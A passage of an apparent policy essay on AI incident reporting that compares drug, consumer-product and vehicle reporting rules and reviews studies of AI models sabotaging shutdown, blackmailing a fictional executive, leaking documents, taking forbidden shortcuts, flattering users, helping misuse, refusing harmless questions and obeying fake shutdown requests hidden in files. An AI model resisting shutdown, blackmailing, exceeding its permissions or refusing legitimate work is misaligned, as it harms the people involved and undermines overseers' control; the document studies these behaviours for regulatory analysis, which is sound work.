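People who hold the notice view want a bad test result to create a duty for the developer, and they care less about what the result is called. Labeling it a hazard creates no such duty. In their view, the result gives the developer information suggesting that a product already in use may be dangerous. The developer should then have to assess that information and, if the danger looks serious, tell a regulator.

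The best support for this view is that US drug companies, makers of consumer goods and carmakers already have to report certain safety information to a federal agency within days, and some of that information comes from outsiders. Lawmakers didn't write these rules for language models, and the rules probably don't cover them. The rules also differ on whether somebody has to be hurt before the duty to report begins, which matters a great deal here.

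### Drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and then relies on the companies that sell them to report problems. Its main rule, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines an adverse drug experience as any adverse event associated with a person's use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related." If the event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it.

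For example, a doctor might tell a company that a patient who took its sleeping pill had a seizure and spent two nights in the hospital. If the label doesn't mention seizures, the company has 15 days to report the case, even if it suspects the patient's epilepsy caused the seizure. It must also investigate promptly and report anything new within 15 days of learning it. Less urgent cases go into periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that.

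The company must promptly review safety information it gets from any source, including doctors, the scientific literature and unpublished papers, and must have written procedures for doing so. If a journal article describes a patient who had a seizure after taking the pill, the company must report the case and attach the article. However, the 15-day duty covers journal articles only if they are case reports or present the results of a formal clinical trial, so an article about seizures in rats would not trigger that duty.

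An individual report has to describe a patient, an adverse event, a suspect drug and the person who first reported the problem. The rat study has no patient, and the definition of an adverse drug experience covers only the use of a drug in humans.

Drug law also requires companies to report some findings that don't involve a patient, with deadlines that depend on the type of finding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Other postmarketing reports*, a company has three working days to tell the FDA that a batch it has distributed is contaminated with bacteria or fails the specification in the drug's approved application, even if nobody has taken a pill from that batch. The rat study would go into the company's annual report, which must cover new toxicological findings from animal and laboratory studies that the company conducted or obtained from others.

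### Consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees goods such as toasters and cribs. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report to the Commission immediately once they have information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product is dangerous. Reportable dangers include defects that could create a substantial risk of injury and unreasonable risks of serious injury or death. *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, the Commission's interpretation of the Act in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines "immediately" as within 24 hours.

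This duty can begin before anyone is hurt. One of the Commission's examples of a defective product is a power tool that comes without adequate instructions and safety warnings, even though no injuries have been reported. Its guidance for businesses states, "The law does not require injury or harm to have occurred."

The Commission says that a firm deciding whether to report should study information from sources such as lawsuits, consumer complaints and independent testing laboratories. A bad laboratory result does not automatically have to be reported. If it isn't clear whether the firm must report, the firm may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

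Suppose a laboratory that tests baby monitors for a magazine finds that one model overheats when it charges under a blanket, and emails the manufacturer. Once an engineer at the company reads the email, the Commission will treat the whole company as having the information, because the engineer can reasonably be expected to understand its significance. The news should ordinarily reach the person responsible for reporting within five working days. The manufacturer might then repeat the test and check its warranty returns for burned batteries. Once it has enough information to support the conclusion that there is a reportable defect, it has 24 hours to report.

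If the manufacturer does nothing, the Commission will still assume after ten working days that the manufacturer knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. This is constructive knowledge, which the Commission calls imputed knowledge. The manufacturer therefore has to check the laboratory's claim even if it doesn't trust the laboratory or its motives.

A firm can report a product to the CPSC while denying that it is defective, and the agency generally keeps the report confidential. Many reports lead to no corrective action. Failing to report can bring civil or criminal penalties, so CPSC staff advise firms, "when in doubt, report."

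Publicity doesn't remove the duty to report either. A firm is excused only if it actually knows that somebody has adequately informed the Commission, which means its staff either have the detailed information they require or have told the firm that they know enough. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer couldn't decline to report a problem just because the tester had already posted it on X.

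### Vehicles and the Jeep recall of 2015

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires a carmaker to report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days after the carmaker or NHTSA determines that it is related to safety. This period can start much later than the CPSC's because it starts with that determination, not with the information that led to it. A carmaker that is slow to decide therefore has longer to report, although its report must include a dated chronology of the events behind the decision, which could reveal the delay.

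The best precedent for the notice view is a vehicle case. In 2015, two security researchers broke into a 2014 Jeep Cherokee through its cellular connection. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports of software flaws, names them as Miller and Valasek. Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, reports that they remotely took over the air conditioning, radio and windshield wipers, and eventually shut off the engine while the Jeep was on a highway.

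When NHTSA opened its inquiry, it had no complaints, crashes, injuries or deaths on file. The only evidence NHTSA (2015) listed was the researchers' public demonstration, and it noted that their report had reached the agency on July 20. On July 23, the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA), submitted its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015), which covered 1,416,376 vehicles.

FCA treated the demonstration as more than a research result. In its letter to owners, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, the company said it had decided that a safety-related defect existed, and it offered them a USB device that would install a software patch. NHTSA examined whether the remedy worked and whether other FCA vehicles had similar radios, and in August FCA recalled another 7,810 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume*.

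Two outsiders deliberately made a product fail after it had gone on sale. Although there was no record of any injury, the manufacturer reported a defect and began to fix it within days. Under the notice view, AI developers should respond in a similar way. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes the opposite approach to flaws that researchers find in good faith. Existing laws therefore differ on what should follow from an outsider's test, and the case for the notice view depends partly on which of them lawmakers take as their model.

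The Jeep case is also easier than the blackmail study. Miller and Valasek stopped a real engine on a highway, whereas Anthropic's researchers tested a real model in an invented company. FCA knew what to patch, but an AI developer usually can't identify the part of a model that produces a threat or send customers a replacement for it.

### A blackmail finding under the drug rule

If the 15-day drug rule applied to AI, would a developer have to report the blackmail that Claude Opus 4 committed in Anthropic's test?

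The finding would not qualify as an adverse event report. It has a product (a particular version of a model), a reporter (the research team) and arguably an event (the threat), but it has no patient, because the executive was invented. The developer also couldn't complete the report by arguing that a real executive would have suffered. Under the FDA's rule, even a real patient's reaction doesn't count as life-threatening just because a more severe version of it might have killed someone.

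The closest match in drug law is the rat study. Handled the same way, a blackmail finding would go into an annual report, and the regulator would learn about it perhaps many months after the researchers published it. That delay may be acceptable for a finding that nobody expects to matter soon, but it is less satisfactory if customers are already giving the model access to their email.

If the drug rule applied to AI models, a developer would have to report a real threat to an executive even if it believed a hostile colleague had set it up, because the rule covers events whether or not the drug caused them. But the developer might not have to report it within 15 days, since that deadline applies only to unexpected events, and Claude Opus 4's safety report described its blackmail at launch. If the safety report counted as the model's label, a real threat would be expected and could wait for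 the next periodic report. The delay makes some sense for drugs, because a doctor can check the label before prescribing, but it would make less sense for an email agent, since the person it threatens may never have chosen to use it.

### A blackmail finding under the product rule

The first question under the CPSC's rule is whether the information reasonably suggests a defect, which includes any "fault, flaw, or irregularity" that makes a product weak or inadequate. A risk of injury alone doesn't make a product defective. A knife can injure people, but it has to be sharp to be useful, so the Commission doesn't consider its sharpness a defect.

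An email agent can do its job without threatening anyone, so blackmail looks more like a defect than like a knife's sharpness. A developer might reasonably reply that the threat comes from something useful, the agent's ability to find its own way to a goal. Another of the Commission's examples counts against this reply. The Commission considers a kite made of electrically conductive material defective because it can electrocute someone if it touches a power line, even though the material also makes the kite beautiful.

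The next question is whether the defect could create a substantial risk of injury. The Commission considers how many defective products are in use, how serious the injury might be and how likely it is. A popular model has a great many users, and if the behavior is a defect, they are all using a product that has it. Likelihood is harder to judge because the blackmail study did not measure it.

That uncertainty makes it harder to call a finding a hazard under the OECD's definition, but under the CPSC's rule it is a reason to report. The Commission accepts that firms usually don't know how likely an injury is when a defect first appears, and it urges them to report if in doubt.

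The law also expects companies to find out, and this may be the strongest argument for the notice view, since the developer holds the deployment traffic. Under a rule like the CPSC's, a regulator would treat the developer as knowing whatever a diligent search of the available records would have shown. The developer therefore couldn't justify not reporting by saying it had never searched. It would have a good reason not to report if it had searched a hundred million sessions and found that no agent had come close to threatening anyone.

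The shutdown results might fit this rule even better than the blackmail results do. The Commission gives the example of a garage exhaust fan whose maker advertises that it will switch on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level. If the fan doesn't switch on, it is defective even if nobody knows why, because people rely on it to remove the fumes. People who tell an agent to stop rely on it in much the same way, so a developer might have to report an agent that ignored clear orders to stop, even if nobody could explain the cause. It is less certain that o3 failed in this way, because the orders in the tests may not have been clear enough.

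Even unclear instructions would not always excuse the developer. The Commission says a safely designed product can be defective if its instructions allow it to present a risk. If a developer told customers in its manual to use a shutdown command that the model often ignored, the manual itself could count as a defect.

All of this is an analogy, and the CPSC probably could not demand a report about Claude Opus 4 today. The Commission's examples of injuries are bodily, such as fractures, burns and concussions. Its definition of serious injury includes "any other significant injury," but that probably doesn't cover a frightened executive or a damaged reputation. The law also applies only to consumer products, which IADC, an association of defense lawyers, describes as articles for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise. An email agent that a company buys for its staff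 doesn't seem to qualify, and a model that runs on the developer's own computers may not be an "article."

A legislature that wanted a similar rule for AI would therefore have to choose its own list of products and harms. California and the EU have already passed AI reporting laws, with their own triggers and deadlines.

### The missing specification

One objection to the notice view is that a language model has no fixed specification. If a pill is labeled 100 milligrams but contains 80, the manufacturer can see that something has gone wrong. Nobody can check a model this way, because it is supposed to respond differently to different prompts and may respond differently to the same prompt twice. When o3 sabotages a shutdown script in 7 runs out of 100, no document specifies how many would have been acceptable.

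This is a good objection to copying the FDA's three-day rule for faulty batches, which depends on the specification in a drug's approved application. It is weaker against the product rules. The CPSC can find a defect in a product that matches its design exactly, if the design presents a risk of injury. In nonbinding guidance on automated driving and other automated safety technologies, NHTSA (2016) similarly states that it can act on a defect whether or not a safety standard exists for the technology, and that software counts as vehicle equipment.

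NHTSA can also compare a component's failure rate with the rates of similar components in other vehicles, and a regulator could compare models in a similar way. For the experiment that Gemini 3.1 Pro often sabotaged, the ten models that never did so provide a rough standard. Lynch and colleagues had partly adjusted that scenario to Gemini, but a regulator could ask for new scenarios that nobody had adjusted to any model.

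NHTSA's approach creates a different problem for the notice view. If the cause of a software hazard is known, NHTSA considers the software defective even if it has never failed in use. The flaw in the Jeep's software had a known cause. If the cause is unknown, the agency checks the product's performance record for "a significant number of failures in normal operation," including foreseeable misuse. The blackmail finding is harder to classify, because nobody has identified its cause inside the model and the scenario was far from normal operation. By NHTSA's standard, the test alone probably wouldn't establish a defect, and the regulator would need evidence from real use.

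A few real threats might be enough evidence. A significant number of failures can be a small share of the total, and if the danger is serious enough, even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries can make a risk unreasonable. But if the regulator has to wait for such threats, the notice view loses some of its advantage over the view that only real events count.

The lack of a specification matters most where people disagree about how a model should behave. A carburetor that starts a fire is clearly defective without one, and so is an office assistant that blackmails the boss. But when GPT-4.1 emailed reporters about a simulated water utility, some people would have seen a fault and others a public service. If a developer published detailed rules for its model's conduct, a regulator could compare the behavior with them, though that might lead the developer to keep the rules vague.

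### The missing test methods

Another objection is that product regulators have relied on agreed test methods for decades. The CPSC enforces mandatory safety standards, and its staff sit on many of the committees that write voluntary ones. AI testers usually write their own scenarios and choose how to score the answers. Gupta and colleagues showed how much the choice of scoring method can change a result. A developer that receives a bad result may not be able to tell within ten working days whether the problem is in the model or the test.

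However, a duty to report can apply before there are agreed tests. The CPSC requires firms to consider consumer complaints, which follow no test method, and it can allow a longer investigation where a firm shows that one is reasonable. NHTSA says it has traditionally written standards for new technology only after the technology is proven, and that it can act on defects in the meantime. The CPSC's mandatory reporting requirements were also new once. In CPSC (1974), which announced the 24-hour deadline, a spokesman called them unprecedented in the history of consumer protection.

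The objection is stronger when applied to how the regulator handles the reports. CPSC staff can close many cases without corrective action because they can judge whether a reported defect is serious. An AI regulator that told developers to report when in doubt might receive hundreds of findings and have no good way to rank them. Anthropic's blackmail study alone could have produced sixteen, one for each model. Staff might then take longer to notice a serious result because they were busy reviewing contrived ones.

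Drug law offers a possible compromise because it separates urgent reports from routine ones. An AI law could require developers to investigate every credible outside finding and summarize the results once a year, and to report within days if they find the same behavior in real use. This would be easier for a regulator to manage than the CPSC's rule, and developers would still have to check whether the behavior occurs in real use. However, a dangerous behavior could go without an urgent report until it appeared in the developer's records, even though a tester had already shown that the model was capable of it.

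## Whether the shutdown-resistance results hold up

Other researchers have repeated Palisade's shutdown tests or built new ones to answer the same question. They also saw models resist shutdown, so the behavior is real. But clearer instructions make most of it disappear, and there is little evidence that the models were trying to survive.

### Palisade's experiment

In Palisade's tests, each model had to request its math problems one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its machine would shut down when it requested the next problem. The model could make the request anyway and leave its work unfinished, or it could interfere with the shutdown and continue. In some versions, Palisade told the model at the start that such a notice might appear and asked it to allow the shutdown.

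The table shows how many times in 100 runs each model sabotaged the shutdown in May 2025, according to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025).

| Model | Told to allow shutdown | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 7 | 79 |
| codex-mini | 12 | 30 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

The higher counts are less surprising than they look, because Palisade asked those models to finish the problems and didn't ask them to let the machine shut down. The lower counts are more worrying, because those models disobeyed a direct request to allow the shutdown. Palisade suspected training was the cause. Newer models practice on math and coding problems, and developers may accidentally reward them more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions.

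Palisade's later study, from September 2025, involved more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, according to Perez (2026) in *The Law of Stop*, a legal scholar's article on the power to halt machines. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in about nine of ten runs without an instruction to allow shutdown. Thorstad reports that when Palisade added a request to allow shutdown to the user's message, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Grok 4's rate was 67% when Palisade made clear that the request applied even if shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2% only when Palisade wrote that allowing shutdown should take priority over literally any other instruction.

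Perez also notes that most models resisted more often when Palisade moved the request to allow shutdown into the system prompt. The system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message and is supposed to prioritize over it. He puts the highest rate among models with an explicit instruction at 97%. The result is awkward for developers because they would normally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

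Thorstad thinks the study supports only weak conclusions because the task could not have caused significant harm, it was a single task in a single study, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and making the instructions clearer still seems to weaken the result. He is asking whether the study supports fears that people could not shut down an AI about to cause an existential catastrophe, and his caution seems right for that question. His point about Grok 4 matters less for classifying a test result. If one released model ignores a plain request to allow shutdown in 72% of runs, its customers have a problem even if the other twelve models always comply.

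### Google DeepMind's follow-up

In July 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a detailed examination of the behavior. They rebuilt a version of the test from Palisade's published transcripts and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, their own company's model. The model had to collect a series of math problems and submit all the answers at the end, so a shutdown in the middle would prevent it from finishing. The third time it requested a problem, it was told that the next request would shut it down.

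Google DeepMind used a stricter measure of compliance than Palisade. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model successfully sabotaged the shutdown. DeepMind counted a run as non-compliant unless the model immediately made the next request. An employee who asked for a minute to save a document before IT restarted the computer would pass Palisade's test and fail DeepMind's.

With no advance warning about shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs. The other 93% notably included runs in which it tried to submit its answers early or save its results, so they should not all be counted as sabotage. In Palisade's May test without the instruction, the same model had sabotaged the shutdown in only 9 of 100 runs. The two setups were not identical, but most of the gap probably arises because one test measured immediate compliance and the other measured sabotage.

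DeepMind then warned the model that a shutdown message might appear and told it to comply. Immediate compliance rose to 84% of runs. In the other runs, the model sometimes looked around the file system and sometimes tried to interfere with the shutdown. Whenever it failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its task or at least avoid losing its progress.

Finally, DeepMind told the model that allowing shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, and that it should keep requesting problems. The model then complied in all 1,000 runs, up from 84%. DeepMind added the second instruction because the model had sometimes done nothing, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown, so some of the earlier failures were attempts to obey. Because DeepMind made both changes at once, its results don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

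The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. DeepMind also told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and all three still complied every time. Full compliance over 1,000 runs is strong evidence, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. DeepMind acknowledges that more runs might produce some failures and that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

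DeepMind also ran a control that used the original instructions but asked for shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, so shutdown didn't conflict with the task. All three models complied in every run. This is probably the best evidence about the cause, because a model that strongly valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist, unlike one that only wanted to finish its math problems.

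Google DeepMind concluded that the results point more to accident risk, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended, than to misalignment, in which the model pursues its own agenda. Its researchers still considered the original finding a legitimate concern, because nobody can write instructions that cover every situation an agent might meet.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. When DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own environment, it found that wording less effective than DeepMind's. Instructions that a person might consider equally clear can therefore affect a model differently.

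A small replication supports both groups. For a one-week project, a participant in a BlueDot program on AI safety ran Palisade's published code on o4-mini, with the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade reported for the same model and condition. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance. When the participant substituted instructions modeled on DeepMind's, resistance fell to zero in another 100 runs. The project covered only one model, but it used Palisade's own code and measure, so DeepMind's success with o4-mini doesn't seem to depend on its rebuilt environment or its stricter definition.

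### Task completion or self-preservation

Press reports made the behavior sound more dramatic. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn*, for example, attributed to Palisade the suggestion that AI models may be developing a "survival drive." Jeffrey Ladish, who co-wrote Palisade's study, has replied that the group never claimed the models had an overall motivation to survive. He and Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, agree that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. Ladish therefore thinks DeepMind's results count against an explanation that Palisade had not offered.

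Ladish also says that not every model Palisade tested stopped resisting when told that shutdown takes precedence. The figures Thorstad reports support him, since Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs under the strongest wording. DeepMind did not test Grok 4, so both groups can be right about their own results. Ladish doesn't think much depends on this point. He is more concerned that researchers can show that a behavior exists without knowing why it happens or when to expect it.

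Self-protective behavior is weak evidence of a will to live. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* summarizes, in Romanian, an argument for this by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and nobody infers that it wants to survive. A language model is more complicated, but it too may keep itself running only because it has a job to finish. Marshall considers it an open question why some resistance remained after researchers gave shutdown priority.

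TRT World reports that models resisted more often when Palisade told them they would never run again, which might suggest a motive beyond completing the task. DeepMind, by contrast, found that a threat to wipe the model made no difference, but it added the threat only after clear instructions had already removed all the resistance. Its test could therefore have detected only an effect strong enough to overcome those instructions. DeepMind says its results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, which this test is too noisy to measure.

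A dramatic threat may also make the test look more like a puzzle. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. The figure was 89% among failures that followed an advance warning. An AI judge classified the runs, and people checked some of its decisions. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers compared the model to an escape room player who hears that taking the key will end the game early, and who might reasonably assume that the announcement is part of the game. This explains the behavior but doesn't make it safe, because a model could make the same mistake about a real shutdown.

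Another participant in that discussion thought the original warning was clear enough. If a teacher tells students to hand over their pens when someone comes to take them, a student who hides a pen can't blame the instructions. This criticism of the word "ambiguity" seems fair. Palisade had asked the models to allow shutdown, and later specified that they should do so even if they had not finished. The models' mistake was giving too much weight to an unfinished math exercise.

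A more basic disagreement was about what the behavior predicts. A critic of DeepMind's post argued that the models had recognized that staying on helps them complete tasks, but had given explicit instructions more weight. Researchers call this kind of reasoning instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals could all find it useful to stay on or to acquire resources. The critic expects this reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. On this view, an instruction about shutdown fixes one symptom, and the same reasoning will lead to other unwanted behavior that no instruction covers.

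The reply from DeepMind's side was that the danger depends on where the goal comes from. If a model resists shutdown only because a user gave it a task, the user or developer can also tell it that shutdown always comes first. A goal that training instilled and that persisted across tasks would be much more dangerous, because that instruction might not override it. Palisade's test gives little evidence of such a goal. But the instruction would normally go in the system prompt, where Palisade found that instructions worked less well. Perez concludes that a reliable way to stop an agent must use controls that the agent cannot alter or bypass.

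### Tests of newer models

Neither dispute shows how models released in 2026 behave. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten newer models on seven workplace tasks. In one, the agent had to preserve an AI training run that a cost-control system was about to terminate. It could use approved tools to save the run's progress and request an extension, or it could disable the shutdown controls. Other tasks offered shortcuts unrelated to shutdown, such as taking cloud credits from another team.

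The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one in 168 runs each. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the approved route worked, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. That rose to 37 of 210 when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the approved route. Describing the task as critical made no difference. This pattern fits the task-completion explanation, since the models misbehaved mainly when they had no permitted way to finish.

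The study's overall rate covers much more than shutdown resistance, so it isn't directly comparable to Palisade's. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also classify Palisade's test as confounded, meaning it doesn't separate the model's own tendencies from the effects of its instructions. They tried to avoid this problem by putting the rules in policy documents and varying one condition at a time.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) studied only shutdown. They took records of agents working on programming tasks, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what the model did next. Some records came from standard sets of test problems and others from real developers' sessions. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, the seven models tested failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on which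 of three sources the tasks came from. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three sources, while the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% in one.

The signature check made a large difference. In earlier runs on one set of tasks, when the agents couldn't confirm who was asking, Qwen's rate was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23.0%. When Fable 5 could check, its rate was 0%. Ignoring an unverified request isn't always a fault, because an attacker can shut down an agent that stops for anyone. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only one.

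Doubt about who was asking does not explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first. When Kimi K3 was asked to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it took this as a reason to hurry and finish. But in about 18% of the labeled failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop and then chose the option for postponing shutdown, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

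These low rates are encouraging, but Biyani and colleagues measured a milder form of resistance than Palisade did. Their agents could refuse, postpone or keep working, but had no opportunity to tamper with the shutdown itself. An agent that prevented the request from arriving would have counted as fully compliant. The study therefore doesn't show that newer models would pass Palisade's test, though it does suggest that a rate measured on one model shouldn't be assumed to apply to its successors. Grok 4 resisted more often than any other model in Palisade's study when told to allow shutdown, whereas Grok 4.6 ignored at most 0.4% of requests when it could verify them.

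### What is settled, and what a classification needs

Palisade and DeepMind agree that some released models interfered with a shutdown, and that how often they did so depended heavily on how the models' instructions were worded. They also largely agree that the models were trying to finish a task. It is still unclear whether a weaker preference for self-preservation also contributed, why clear instructions failed in a few runs, and whether more capable models will resist more strongly.

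The OECD's definitions of an incident and a hazard don't depend on motive, so we can classify the result without settling these questions. Whether it counts as a hazard depends on which model resisted shutdown, what instructions it had, and whether customers use it under similar conditions.

The cause matters more when a developer has to choose a remedy. If unclear priorities caused the resistance, better instructions and training may be enough, but a lasting preference for staying on would require a remedy that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The cause also affects predictions about future models, but a regulator could record a fault in a current model without making those predictions.

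On the notice view, the replications strengthen the case for making a developer investigate, because the developer could no longer dismiss the result as one group's error. The developer would also know what to look for. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade argues that "in the real world, AI models will often face conflicting instructions." If that is true of requests to stop, DeepMind's explanation makes the finding more relevant to customers, because people in a hurry to stop an agent are unlikely to spell out carefully which instructions take priority.

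## What AI companies' tests of rivals' models show

Some of the best-known findings about misaligned behavior in released models come from companies that sell competing models. Anthropic's blackmail study covered models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI later tested each other's models by agreement. These tests are good evidence that similar failures occur in several companies' models, but they don't reliably show whose models are safest.

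### The blackmail study of June 2025

Anthropic gave each model the role of Alex, an email agent that could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, Anthropic instructed the model to serve American interests. The emails showed that the fictional company was adopting a more global strategy, and that Kyle, the executive having the affair, would replace Alex that day with a model that supported the new strategy.

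Other emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and that anyone who took over his job would agree with him. Nobody told the model to blackmail Kyle. Anthropic ran the test 100 times on each model and used Claude Sonnet 3.7, along with some automatic text matching, to decide which runs counted as blackmail.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model blackmailed Kyle. In the second version, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails said its replacement would have the same priorities.

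| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 |
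| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

Press coverage focused on the top of this list. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate. It did among the five models in Anthropic's headline chart, but seven of the sixteen models tested had lower rates.

The second column suggests that high rates can have different causes. When Anthropic removed the conflicting goal, GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing Kyle, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still blackmailed him in 78% of runs, so OpenAI and Google would need to look for different problems. No model blackmailed anyone in a control version with neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict, so knowing about the affair was not enough to cause blackmail.

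When Anthropic also told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, the model's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. In a similar scenario, where the model could leak confidential documents to a rival firm, a direct instruction reduced leaking only from 96% to 75%. Clear instructions worked much better in Google DeepMind's shutdown tests. Anthropic tested only simple prohibitions, though, and better wording might have worked better.

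In another experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. Over 500 runs, the model called the situation real in 21.4%, called it a test in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

These figures imply an overall blackmail rate of at most about 30%, so merely raising the question made blackmail much less common. Anthropic suggests that models may assume a situation is real unless something prompts them to wonder. If so, the original 96% rate can't be dismissed as play-acting. However, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what caused its behavior. The comparison also wasn't controlled, because the model itself decided which runs were real and which were tests.

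### An inside finding for Claude, an outside one for everyone else

Anthropic's study was an outside test of competitors' models, including Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Grok, but its Claude results were a developer's findings about its own product. Anthropic could change how it trained Claude in response, whereas it could only publish the Gemini results and hope that Google would act on them.

Anthropic said it knew of no such behavior in real deployments of its own models or other companies' models. But Anthropic has no access to Google's customer records, so its statement is much weaker evidence about Gemini than about Claude.

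Anthropic has a commercial interest in how its competitors' models perform, but this study's design put Claude at a disadvantage. Anthropic had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often, and it did not look for scenarios in which rival models fail and Claude behaves well. This makes it more surprising that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Claude Opus 4's rate.

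A low rate in one scenario can be misleading because the same model may misbehave often in another. Qwen3-235B used blackmail in only 9% of runs, but it leaked confidential documents in 76% of runs of a version of the espionage scenario that involved no threat of replacement. Claude Sonnet 4's results were roughly the reverse, at 79% for blackmail and 17% for leaking. Ranking the two models by blackmail rate therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by leak rate.

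### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the exchange that OpenAI and Anthropic published in August 2025, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A Claude-based auditor simulated the users and environments in thousands of conversations, and Claude also scored the results. Bowman and colleagues found that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned," but that all the models showed some concerning behavior.

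The clearest problem was misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making illegal drugs. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise. In the worst cases, a model first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help but later encouraged the delusions. This was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

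Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. But in their detailed results, o4-mini did worse than Claude on many measures, including misuse. The results support the conclusion much better for o3, although it refused harmless requests somewhat more often than the other models.

Anthropic had to modify the blackmail scenario to test the two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which then blackmailed the executive in 9% and 1% of runs. Bowman and colleagues say these rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, so they don't show that o3 was ten times safer than Claude Opus 4. The researchers recommend treating blackmail results as "existence proofs" that models will do such things when given certain prompts.

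Bowman and colleagues also admit that their tools put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and the software handled tools such as file searches through plain text instead of OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In the tests for deception and self-preservation, the auditor and the scorer often failed to track complicated situations, so they gave no numbers for those behaviors.

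OpenAI ran its own tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were best at following the system prompt when a user's message contradicted it. They were generally weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When OpenAI asked them factual questions without letting them search the web, they refused to answer as many as 70%. This kept their error rate low but made them less useful.

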